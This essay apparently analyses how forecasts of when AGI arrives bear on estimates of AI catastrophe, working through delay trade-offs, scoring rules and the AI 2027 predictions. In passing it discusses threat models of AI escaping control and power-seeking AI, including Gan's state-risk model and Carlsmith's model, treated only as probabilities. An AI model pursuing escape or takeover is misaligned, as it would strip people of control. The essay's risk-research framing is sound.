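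But his rule compares yearly rates, not totals for the century. Spread evenly, a risk of 8% per century is about 0.08% a year, roughly a twelfth of the 1% a year that research removes. The whole 8% would have to fall within about eight years to match that rate. His numbers therefore favor delay more strongly than he suggests, unless several dangerous technologies arrive close together and superintelligence could come just in time to deal with them.

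The exact rule favors delay even more. Let r be the risk from superintelligence today, d the amount by which a year of research lowers it, and h the chance that something else destroys civilization during that year. Without a delay, the chance of coming through safely is 1 − r. With a one-year delay it is (1 − h)(1 − r + d), which is larger whenever

h < d / (1 − r + d)

With r at 50% and d at one point, the break-even value of h is 1.96%, almost twice McAleese's figure. A catastrophe during the wait would destroy a future that had only about an even chance of surviving superintelligence anyway, so the expected loss is smaller than h alone suggests. As r falls toward zero, the break-even value falls toward 1%. Bostrom attributes a continuous version of this condition to a 2021 model by Binder.

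### If the rate or the shape is wrong

McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain and hopes they are within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to decide whether to wait at all. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.08% a year, launching at once is better only if research reduces the risk from AI by less than 0.04 percentage points a year, so his estimate of that rate could be 25 times too high without changing the decision. The margin is smaller if the years just before superintelligence are unusually dangerous. Forethought thinks they may be, because early AI could help people engineer pandemics and great powers might fight over who gets superintelligence first. If those years carried a 1% risk each, research would have to remove at least half a point a year to justify waiting, and his estimate is only twice that.

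Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favor an earlier launch than progress at a rate in between. When progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is little left to wait for, and when it's very slow, waiting achieves little.

Bostrom's waits are much shorter than McAleese's, usually no more than a few years, because he counts only the interests of people alive today. They have about forty years left on average, so their background risk of death is closer to 2.5% a year, mostly from disease and old age. That is above the 1.96% threshold, so launching immediately would be better even under McAleese's assumptions. These deaths don't count toward a forecast of extinction, though.

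The assumption that alignment progress is linear needs more scrutiny, especially from forecasters who want a separate risk estimate for each arrival date. McAleese had three reasons for expecting the rate to change. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, which slows progress later. More people join the field, which speeds it up. And alignment work becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can study systems more like the final one. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out. He also argued that even uneven progress has a linear average, but a forecaster can't tell from a fifty-year average how much progress an extra year would bring in 2030 or 2060.

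Bostrom expects progress in phases. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess at the final design. Once AGI exists, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown. The table compares this pattern with two smoother ones, all starting at 50% in 2022. The first row is McAleese's, and the numbers in the other rows are invented.

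| How the risk falls | Arrival in 2032 | Arrival in 2052 | Arrival in 2072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point a year | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 2% of the remaining risk each year | 41% | 27% | 18% |
| 0.3 points a year, with launch on arrival | 47% | 41% | 35% |
| 0.3 points a year, then 15 points during a one-year pause before launch | 32% | 26% | 20% |

The first two rows are almost the same in 2032 but 18 points apart in 2072, so the assumed shape matters most for late arrivals. In the last row, pausing for a year once the system is finished removes 15 points, while taking twenty more years to build it removes six. If progress comes in such a burst, the arrival date matters less than what developers do just after it.

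Pausing at that stage also carries risk. Gan applies the distinction between state and step risk to AI itself. Training a stronger model carries a one-off step risk, and running a capable model carries a state risk that adds up every month, since the model could escape control at any time. Slowing down leaves the step risk unchanged and adds months of state risk, so it is worthwhile only if safety research reduces the danger faster than the extra months add to it.

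If nearly all the danger came from such a continuing risk, and it lasted for centuries, the arrival date would hardly matter, because it would affect only when the exposure started. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly finds, in a model of whether the benefits of scientific progress justify its dangers, that starting the dangerous period in fifteen years instead of next year raises the acceptable annual risk by only about 17%.

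### How good would the future be without a takeover?

A forecaster may care about more than survival, because humanity could avoid an AI takeover and still end up under a permanent dictatorship. Forethought therefore compared the expected value of the future if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, assuming in each case that there is no AI takeover. On its scale, 0 is the value of the future after a takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future.

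The note makes the strong assumption that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best. To reach one, humanity has to avoid four failures in the next century. First, fewer than twenty people might take control of nearly all the world's resources. Second, a war, pandemic or other disaster might cause extinction or do lasting damage. Third, too few people with good enough values might hold power. Fourth, people might fix their values too early, or fail to reach fair agreements with those who hold other values. The note's authors, Mia and Will, each estimated the chance of avoiding each failure, given that those above it in the table had not happened, and multiplied the results.

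| Chance of avoiding | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Too little power for good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Failures of reflection or agreement | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
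| Value of the future, as reported | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia's four estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but the ranking stays the same. Mia and Will both rank 2035 first, with a value about 1.3 times that of 2027 in Mia's estimates and 1.5 times in Will's.

Mia's first row combines two opposing trends. If AI research were automated by 2027, she gives a United States with a decisive lead over other countries a 22% chance of a coup. For 2045 she gives only about 7%, because she expects a slower takeoff and better-prepared people. She also raises the chance that China gets the decisive lead from 10% to 50%, and she assumes that a Chinese lead would result in extreme concentration of power about half the time. The American part of the risk therefore falls from 19 percentage points to about 2, while the Chinese part rises from 5 to 25. Nearly all of the risk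 she sees in 2045 depends on her assumption about a Chinese lead, for which the note offers little support.

Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the two rows about values and reflection, which are also the least certain. Mia calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and Will says he is particularly unsure about the last row. If Mia had given 2027 eight more points in each of those rows, it would have come out slightly ahead of 2035. The authors had expected later dates to look better, and they warn that a slightly different model, or making the estimates "on a different day", could have put the earliest date first.

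These figures leave out the risk of takeover, which Forethought thinks is probably lower for later dates. To include it, a forecaster has to multiply each value by the chance of avoiding takeover. If the risk of takeover is 50% for 2027, 40% for 2035 and 30% for 2045, Mia's values become 0.105, 0.162 and 0.098, and Will's become 0.022, 0.041 and 0.030. 2035 still ranks first for both, but 2045 now ranks above 2027 for Will and still ranks below it for Mia. A forecaster can therefore expect the lowest risk of takeover from the latest date and the best future from an earlier one without contradiction.

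### Learning of a delay and causing one

Forecasts of the risk if AGI arrives late don't measure the risk after a deliberate delay. One reason is that a late arrival is evidence that AGI was hard to build, and that difficulty is a reason to expect a slow takeoff. A government that holds AGI back doesn't make it harder to build, so it gets only the benefit of the extra time.

An example with invented numbers separates the two effects. Suppose AGI is either easy to build, with a fast takeoff and a 50% risk of catastrophe, or hard to build, with a slow takeoff and a 20% risk. Each year of safety research after 2030 lowers the risk by half a percentage point in both cases. If AGI arrives in 2030, a forecaster will be 80% confident that it was easy to build, so she will estimate the risk at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20%, or 44%. If it doesn't arrive until 2045, she will be only 20% confident that it was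 easy, which lowers her estimate to 26%. The fifteen additional years of research lower it by another 7.5 points, to 18.5%.

Suppose that companies could have built AGI in 2030 but a treaty stopped them until 2045. She still thinks there's an 80% chance that AGI is easy to build, so her estimate of the risk falls by only 7.5 points, from 44% to 36.5%. That is less than a third of the 25.5-point drop after she got news of an equally late arrival that wasn't deliberate. Likewise, if AGI comes sooner than expected because it turned out to be easy, her estimate should rise by more than if it came sooner because investors spent more on chips.

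The treaty could also do harm that an unplanned delay would not. Bostrom lists ways a pause can backfire: research moves to less careful countries or into secret programs, a military exemption shifts it toward weapons, or a pause that comes too early makes people unwilling to accept a later one that would help more. But a treaty that worked would be evidence that governments can cooperate on AI, which ought to lower the estimate. The next table shows which of the earlier arguments still apply when the delay is deliberate.

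| What changes with a later date | Usual effect on the outcome | If AGI is late because it is hard | If people delay it on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Better | Applies | Applies if the research continues |
| Speed of takeoff | Better | Applies | No reason to expect a slower one |
| Institutions and familiarity with AI | Better | Applies | Applies if weaker AI keeps spreading |
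| Exposure to other catastrophes | Worse | Applies | Applies |
| Methods used to build AGI | Worse if current ones are unusually safe | Applies if current methods fail | Depends on what research the delay allows |
| Unused computing capacity | Worse | Applies if algorithms are the obstacle | Applies unless chip production slows too |
| Which countries lead | Disputed | Applies | Depends on who joins the delay |

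### If spread matters more than invention

All of these arguments assume that the arrival of AGI is the event that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They regard AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity and expect it to spread just as slowly, over decades, because companies must develop useful products, retrain workers and reorganize, and governments must write new rules. Narayanan says in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real work inside organizations, which limits how fast it can spread regardless of what laboratories achieve.

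Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to danger. An AI system's *capability* is the range of tasks it can do, while its *power* is how much it can change the world. Power depends on what people connect the system to and what they let it do without supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have good reasons to keep AI under supervision, and they want regulation to strengthen those reasons. A newly invented AGI would then have little power at first, and people could correct mistakes as they gave it more.

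The date of AGI's invention matters much less if AGI spreads slowly. Suppose AGI needs thirty years after its invention to spread widely enough to do its greatest good or harm. Moving the invention from 2030 to 2040 then moves that point from 2060 to 2070, and the time to prepare, counted from 2026, grows from 34 years to 44, an increase of less than a third. If AGI had its full effect on arrival, the same delay would lengthen the time to prepare from 4 years to 14. Since AI short of AGI is already spreading, some of the thirty years may pass before anyone invents AGI, which would make the invention date matter even less.

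The view also weakens the case for Forethought's concern about which country leads. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that knowledge of how to build AI spreads between countries too quickly for any of them to stay ahead for long, and that the advantage goes to the country that uses AI most effectively. In their 2025 assessment, China was at most a year behind in models but much further behind in cloud computing, digitization and worker training.

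The comparison with electricity is better evidence about the economy than about extinction, because a system able to escape control could do so from inside the company that built it, before any other business used it. The gap between invention and use might also shrink. In the Asterisk conversation, Ajeya Cotra asked what would happen if AI became better at transferring skills from areas with plentiful data to areas with little, so that it had less to learn on each job.

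Narayanan and Kapoor think AI that improves itself would still run into limits on computing power, data and real-world experiments. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, in which case AI progress might accelerate without limit and have some sudden effects, and they want early-warning systems for this. Their view therefore allows the risk to depend somewhat on when AGI arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives their view a 70% chance of being right and, if it is right, puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% for any arrival date. If it is wrong, she puts the risk at 50% for AGI in 2030 and 30% for AGI in 2045. Her overall estimates are 16.4% for 2030 and 10.4% for 2045, and the six-point difference comes entirely from the 30% chance that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong.

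## How far does a timeline error move the outcome estimate?

Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe given AGI falls by half a percentage point for each year that AGI takes to arrive. She then decides that her whole timeline was ten years too early. Every arrival she had considered now comes after ten more years of decline, which are worth five points, so her average risk falls by five points too. If the risk falls by s percentage points a year and the timeline shifts by d years, her arrival-conditional estimate changes by

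s × d

The estimate falls if the dates move later and rises if they move earlier. If s is zero, changing the dates doesn't change the estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 10% regardless of when AGI arrives stays at 10% whether her dates were wrong by five years or by fifty.

When the risk falls in a straight line, the formula is exact for a timeline of any shape, and d is the change in the mean arrival date. The median and the mode move by the same amount if the whole timeline shifts, but not if a forecaster revises only the late tail. For Kokotajlo's timeline, moving the average of the last 10% of the probability from 2060 to 2130 made the mean seven years later and left the median at 2030. At half a point a year, that alone would lower the estimate by 3.5 points. The actual drop should be smaller, because no risk can fall in a straight line forever. At McAleese's rate of one point a year,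 a risk of 50% in 2022 reaches zero in 2072, so moving AGI's arrival from 2080 to 2130 would not lower it further.

Bostrom and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* both treat risk as falling by a constant proportion each year, so a given shift in the timeline multiplies any starting estimate by the same factor. At 2% a year, a ten-year delay multiplies it by 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. A 60% estimate then drops 11 points to 49%, while a 6% estimate drops about one point to 4.9%. This model fits Lifland's thread better than subtracting the same number of points per year from everyone's estimate, because the respondents agreed more about the proportion of risk that would remain than about the drop in points.

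### Two timelines and two sets of risks

The next table combines two timelines with two sets of risks. One timeline and one set of risks are Lifland's from 2022. The short timeline is invented and gives AGI a 75% chance of arriving before 2040, compared with 37% in Lifland's. The steeper risks come from another respondent in his thread.

| AGI arrives | Lifland's timeline | Short timeline | Lifland's risks | Steeper risks |
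|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 0% | 65% | 75% |
| 2025–2029 | 8% | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 35% | 55% | 50% |
| 2040–2059 | 25% | 15% | 50% | 20% |
| 2060 or later | 38% | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| Average risk on Lifland's timeline | | | 50.45% | 28.9% |
| Average risk on the short timeline | | | 55.25% | 48.3% |

Switching to the short timeline adds 4.8 points to Lifland's estimate and 19.4 to the other respondent's. In both cases the switch takes 28 points of probability from the last period and adds 32 to 2025–2029. The effects differ because Lifland puts the risk at 45% in the last period and 60% in 2025–2029, while the other respondent puts it at 10% and 67%. Joel Becker's answers run from 10% down to 9%, so the switch would change his estimate by about 0.4 points.

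The timeline also affects how much these forecasters seem to disagree. On Lifland's timeline, his estimate and the steeper one are more than 21 points apart. On the short timeline they are seven points apart, because most of the probability falls in years for which both forecasters give similar risks. Two forecasters who expect AGI soon could therefore report nearly the same risk and never discover that they disagree about how risky a later arrival would be.

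To compare these results with the formula, each period needs a representative year. If those years are 2024, mid-2027, 2035, 2050 and 2080, the mean arrival date is about 2055 on Lifland's timeline and 2039 on the short one, a shift of 16 years. His risk estimates fall by 15 points between mid-2027 and 2080, or 0.29 points a year, so the formula predicts a change of 4.7 points, close to the 4.8 in the table.

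For the steeper risks, the formula predicts about 18 points, which is slightly too low because the short timeline moves a lot of probability into the early years, when the decline is fastest. The decline averages 1.1 points a year, but it is about two points a year until 2050 and a third of a point after that. The difference is even larger in the Metaculus forecasts, which drop by about three points a year between the late 2020s and the mid-2030s and by almost nothing after 2050. If they were right, a five-year error would matter far more to someone deciding between 2028 and 2033 than to someone deciding between 2065 and 2070. The value of s should therefore come from the years in which the forecaster's probability moves.

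### How large is s?

A ten-year timeline error moves McAleese's outcome estimate by ten points and Lifland's by about three. In Lifland's thread, the median respondent's risk estimate fell by 38 points between timelines of 2025–2029 and 2060 or later, or about seven points per decade. For the middle half of respondents, the decline was between two and ten points per decade.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by the pseudonymous Froolow, surveyed 42 people from the AI risk community about when they expected AGI and how likely each step toward a catastrophe was. The probabilities from those who expected AGI before 2070 did not differ significantly from the probabilities from those who expected it later. But only seven people gave a date after 2070, and three more gave 2070 itself, so the survey could easily have missed a large difference. Like the poll of summit attendees, it compared different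 people with each other.

The same author later built a simulation that varied the date directly. Each run draws dates from survey answers, and the outcome depends on which event comes first: a solution to the alignment problem, a catastrophe caused by AI that has escaped human control, or an unrelated disaster such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent world dictatorship. Moving AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk from out-of-control AI. Delaying AGI by one year raised the chance of a good future with AI by about 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of McAleese's rate, although the author doubted that the model was good enough to support that figure.

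AI risk is lower in the simulation partly because other disasters sometimes happen first. The risk from out-of-control AI was 6.7%, compared with 9.8% in a version that ignored dates, and the author noted that quite a lot of the difference had gone to outcomes such as nuclear war. A change in the date should therefore affect a forecast of extinction from any cause less than a forecast of extinction from AI. With McAleese's figures, the gap is small. Ten years of delay lower the AI risk from 50% to 40%, but other dangers add about 0.08% a year during the delay, so the chance of surviving everything rises by 9.5 points rather than 10.

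### Estimates with a deadline

A fixed-date forecast depends on the timeline even if s is zero. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% whenever AGI arrives, and any catastrophe follows quickly, then a forecaster who cuts the chance of arrival by 2050 from 80% to 50% cuts her estimate of the risk by 2050 from 8% to 5%. If she also lowers the 10% to 7% because she thinks later arrival makes AGI safer, her estimate falls to 3.5%.

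If a forecaster moves her timeline ten years later, the probability of AGI arriving by a deadline falls by the amount she had assigned to the last ten years before it. How much this changes her outcome forecast depends on the deadline. The table shows the effect for an invented timeline and a constant risk of 10%. Before the shift, AGI has an 88% chance of arriving by 2090. After the shift, it has the same chance of arriving by 2100.

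| Deadline | Chance of AGI by then | After a ten-year delay | Risk by the deadline | After the delay | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2040 | 50% | 20% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 60% |
| 2050 | 65% | 50% | 6.5% | 5.0% | 23% |
| 2060 | 75% | 65% | 7.5% | 6.5% | 13% |
| 2100 | 90% | 88% | 9.0% | 8.8% | 2% |

A ten-year delay changes the 2030 forecast most in relative terms, because every AGI arrival date it included now falls after 2030. The 2040 forecast changes most in percentage points, since AGI was most likely to arrive in the 2030s. The 2100 forecast hardly changes, because most of the arrival dates it included are early enough to still fall before 2100.

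A timeline error changes the estimate for a distant deadline more if the harm is slow to develop. If a catastrophe took forty years to develop after AGI arrived, only AGI that arrived by 2060 could cause one by 2100. The forecast for 2100 would then match the one in the 2060 row, and a ten-year delay would lower it by 13% instead of 2%.

Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. If the panel's dates were all eleven years too early, the chance by 2050 would drop to 20%. The risk from AGI by 2050 would then also halve, assuming the risk given arrival stayed the same. Disagreements about the risk by 2035 may therefore be mostly about dates. A delay of a decade or so matters much less to the risk by 2200, so people who disagree about that probably disagree about AI itself.

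A well-known model of AI risk includes a timeline estimate as one of its factors. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version of the model, which comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on AI that seeks power against human wishes. The model multiplies six probabilities. The first is the probability that, by a deadline, usually 2070, it becomes feasible to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and understand their strategic situation. The other five cover the incentives to build these systems, the difficulty of making them safe, and the steps from there to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimates give a 5% probability of catastrophe. Halving the first probability and keeping the other five the same would halve the result to 2.5%.

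Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, asked other researchers to fill in the six numbers. Their answers to the date question varied so much that the distribution fitted to them is almost flat. Two reviewers who answered 25% and 75% to that question, and agreed on everything else, would get risk estimates that differ by a factor of three. The deadline is not a variable in the calculation, so a user who moves it from 2070 to 2100 has to raise the probabilities by hand. Otherwise, the result will still be the risk by 2070.

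Froolow's essay compares Carlsmith's 5% with the 15% that the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, gave for a catastrophe if AGI is invented. Part of the gap exists because Carlsmith's figure includes futures in which the AI doesn't arrive by 2070. That would explain the whole gap only if the chance of arrival by 2070 were one in three. The Future Fund's estimate also differs from Carlsmith's because it counts catastrophes after 2070 and leaves out those in which people misuse an AI they control.

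### What a wide timeline protects against

If risk falls linearly as the date gets later, spreading a forecast over a wider range of dates doesn't reduce the effect of an error that shifts them all equally. Moving every date by ten years changes the estimate by 10s, where s is the yearly fall in risk. A wider range does reduce the effect when risk changes mainly around a particular date, or when only the middle of the timeline was wrong.

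The same timeline error can move an outcome estimate more when the forecast is concentrated in fewer years. Suppose that AGI would carry a 60% risk if it arrived before 2035 and a 20% risk if it arrived later, perhaps because an effective treaty comes into force that year. One forecaster spreads her probability evenly over the ten years from 2030 to 2039. Half of it falls before 2035, so her estimate is 40%. If she moves her timeline five years later, none of it falls before 2035, and her estimate drops by 20 points to 20%. Another forecaster spreads his probability evenly over the fifty years from 2030 to 2079. Only a tenth of it falls before 2035, so his estimate is 24%, and the same five-year shift lowers it by four points to 20%.

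When only the middle of a timeline forecast is wrong, the formula must also include the share of the probability that moves. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that current methods will lead to AGI in about 2032, and spreads the other 40% over later decades in case they don't. If she decides that current methods will take until 2042, the 60% moves ten years later and the 40% doesn't move, so her mean arrival date moves six years later. If her outcome estimate falls by half a percentage point for each year of delay, it falls by three points, rather than the five it would fall if all the probability moved ten years.

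Shah and colleagues argue for a wide range of dates like this because published forecasts disagree so much and technological development is hard to predict. A risk calculation that uses only a single year loses the benefit of that range. In the survey behind Froolow's simulation, the median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a calculation based on those medians, alignment always comes a few years too late, and moving one median by six years would reverse the result. But about a fifth of the answers put alignment first. The simulation sampled from all the answers, so alignment came first in some runs, and a six-year shift would change the number of those runs without reversing every result.

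A wider timeline makes only the average risk estimate more stable and leaves the estimate for each arrival period unchanged. In the table of two timelines, the respondent whose risk estimates vary more with the arrival date gives 67% if AGI arrives in the late 2020s and 10% if it arrives after 2060, however widely the probability is spread between those periods.

### When the date and the takeoff have the same cause

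Switching timelines in the earlier table changed the probability that AGI arrives in each period but not the risk if it arrives then. Keeping that risk fixed is a mistake if whatever brought the dates forward also changed how dangerous AGI would be at any given date.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a median estimate of about 10³⁶ arithmetic operations to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. If the median were 10³¹ instead, a hundred thousand times less, companies could afford to train AGI sooner. Takeoff, the period between AI that can do 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that can do all of it, would also be much shorter. The author would then give about a 40% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, 70% that it lasts less than three years, and 90% that it lasts less than ten.

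Suppose a forecaster who assumed the higher requirement gave a 30% chance to a takeoff of under three years, which she thinks would add 20 percentage points to the risk. She also thinks that, for a given takeoff speed, the risk falls by one point for each year that AGI takes to arrive. She now accepts the lower requirement, which moves her timeline ten years earlier and raises her chance of a fast takeoff to 70%. The formula adds ten points for the earlier date, but the higher chance of a fast takeoff adds another eight. If she changed only the date, she would miss almost half of the 18-point increase.

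She should not make this addition to risks like those in Lifland's thread, because it could count the effect of a fast takeoff twice. Respondents who gave a high risk for AGI before 2030 may already have assumed that arriving that early would mean a fast takeoff.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) avoids the problem by forecasting dates and takeoff speeds together. It predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. Someone who adopts the later date but keeps her old view of the takeoff is assuming that, until coding is automated, AI will speed up research less than she used to think, but that afterwards it will speed it up just as much, which could be true but would need a reason.

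A common cause also distorts fixed-date forecasts that multiply separate averages. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, it has an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 and carries a 20% risk. If it is hard, the figures are 20% and 4%. The average chance of arrival is 50% and the average risk is 12%, which multiply to 6%. But the risk by 2050 is 16% in the easy case and 0.8% in the hard case, so the correct figure is their average, 8.4%. The missing 2.4 points are the *covariance* of the two quantities, a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

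E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here x is the chance of arrival by the deadline, y is the risk given arrival, and E is the average over possible cases. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* acknowledges that its factors are probably correlated but treats them as independent. Froolow does the same and calls the method "incredibly brittle" when the factors are correlated. The correlation could also be negative. In Froolow's example, the best route to AGI is copying a human brain in software, and alignment is easy because the copy already has human values. The cases in which AGI arrives would then be safer than average, and multiplying the averages would overstate the risk.

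In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe doesn't depend on the calendar date. The model starts when AI automates software engineering and sets the stock of safety knowledge to zero at that point, leaving out any earlier safety research. Whether this happens in 2028 or 2038, a company that continues at full speed runs a 75% risk of catastrophe. If it instead delays each later advance by up to a year and uses the freed computing power for safety research, the risk can fall to 8%, even if that research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. A forecaster who accepted the model could therefore be wrong about the arrival date by ten years without changing her risk estimate, but misjudging whether the company would follow this policy could put her estimate off by 67 percentage points.

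## When does a timeline forecast count as seriously wrong?

A missed date counts seriously against a forecaster if she gave very little probability to what happened. Even an ideal forecaster will see about half of her median dates pass before the event. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028. If 2028 ends without AGI, that alone won't make his forecast seriously wrong, because he gave that result nearly even odds.

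A result is a *miss* if the forecaster's own published distribution gave it a very low probability. The cut-off is arbitrary, but 5% in each tail is a common choice. With that cut-off, the forecaster has missed if AGI arrives before her 5th percentile date or still doesn't exist at her 95th.

How much a result should lower our trust in her depends on what other forecasters expected. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If she gave arrival by some date a probability of q, and the date passes without AGI, she gave 1 − q to what happened. A rival can have given it at most 100%, so the likelihood ratio against her is at most

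1 / (1 − q)

If AGI hasn't arrived by a given date, the likelihood ratio favoring a rival who was certain it wouldn't is 2 at the forecaster's median, 10 at her 90th percentile and 20 at her 95th. Real rivals are less certain, so the ratios are usually smaller. Suppose her median is 2030 and her 95th percentile is 2045, while a rival gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2045. If 2030 passes without AGI, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6 in the rival's favor. If 2045 also passes without AGI, the ratio for the whole period is 0.5 / 0.05, or 10. Someone who initially gave the two forecasts equal weight would give hers 38% after 2030, but only 9% after 2045.

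If every rival forecaster had also given the result about a 5% chance, the ratio would be close to 1, and no forecast would look much worse than the others. The forecasters would all have missed, probably because they overlooked the same thing.

### Scoring three forecasts from April 2025

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published their predictions for one milestone in *AI 2027*, the *superhuman coder*, alongside those of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. FutureSearch (2025) has kept its own account of the disagreement online as a record. The milestone is reached when the leading AI company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

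FutureSearch expected a longer gap between good benchmark scores and real engineering work. Two of its forecasters thought AI would need about 18 months, at the 2024 rate of progress, to learn to work without ready-made feedback such as automatic tests. Lifland estimated 6 months and Jurkovic 3. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* adds a separate problem, which is that a team of agents has to divide up a project and combine the pieces.

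The table's first three columns are the published percentiles. The chance by mid-2028 is approximate because it comes from a straight line between the 10% and 50% points, treating each year as its midpoint.

| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Chance by mid-2028 | Brier score if it hasn't arrived | Brier score if it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2026 | 2028 | 2040 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
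| Lifland | 2026 | 2030 | After 2050 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| FutureSearch | 2027 | 2033 | After 2050 | 17% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. It is a *proper* scoring rule, which means forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. If Lifland believes 30% and reports it, he expects a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If he reported 10% to look cautious, he would expect 0.25.

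If no superhuman coder exists by mid-2028, FutureSearch will score best and Jurkovic worst, but the likelihood ratio between them will be only 0.83 / 0.5, or 1.7. If one does exist, the ratio will be 3 in Jurkovic's favor.

The *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The logarithmic score is better than the Brier score for very small probabilities. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, although the first person gave it ten times the probability.

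A scoring rule also penalizes vague forecasts, which almost never fail the test for a miss. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over the next hundred years can't miss on the late side for 95 years. But she gave only 1% to the year AGI arrives, so a rival who gave that year 10% will beat her by a likelihood ratio of 10.

A forecast's Brier score depends on the choice of deadline, so a critic who picks the deadline afterwards can pick one that makes a preferred forecast score well. Averaging the score over every possible deadline prevents this, but nobody can complete the calculation until the AI has arrived.

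### The scenario and the forecasts behind it

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a superhuman coder exists by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. At publication, two of its authors had later medians for AGI, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Lifland got his by adding a year to his superhuman-coder date. Kokotajlo did consider 2027 the single most likely year, and Lifland and Jurkovic's models all had it among the most likely years for a superhuman coder. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, or about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

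In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one is more useful for thinking through what might happen. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11%. So errors in a detailed story don't show that the probabilities behind it were wrong.

Even if 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, none of the April 2025 forecasters will have missed. By the same straight-line method, Jurkovic gave that result about 60%, Lifland 75% and FutureSearch 87%, so it would favor one forecast over another by a likelihood ratio of at most 1.4. The outcome can't fall past the late end of Jurkovic's 80% interval until 2040, or past the late end of the other two until after 2050. FutureSearch could miss much sooner if a superhuman coder arrives before its 10th percentile,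 which was 2027.

Some of the press reports that compared Kokotajlo's old mode with newer medians also mixed up the forecasters. TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027". The early 2030s date was Lifland's, and his median for the similar milestone of a superhuman coder had been 2030, not 2027. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 in early 2026.

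The AI Futures Project attributes part of the confusion to its own website, where the default date was based on Lifland's numbers and several newspapers mistook it for Kokotajlo's view. It also concedes that it had not shown its old medians or its new modes very prominently. In any case, a forecaster who revises her date before it passes has changed her mind rather than missed a prediction, and the size of the change is some indication of how good she now thinks the old forecast was.

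### Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace

The AI 2027 scenario includes many predictions for dates before 2027, so it could be checked early. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports the measured speed of progress as a percentage of the predicted speed. The overall result in February was about 65%.

The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that AI would rise from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, while the scenario predicted that leading companies would reach that value in June.

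The 65% figure also depends on the averaging method. The mean pace across individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. The graders got 65% by averaging within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. That is reasonable, since they were less uncertain about computing power than about what AI would do with it.

In one case, even the forecast was uncertain, because the curve the authors had displayed contained an error. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete with a given reliability. Progress on the horizon at 80% reliability was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the authors' model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 66% of the pace of the displayed curve.

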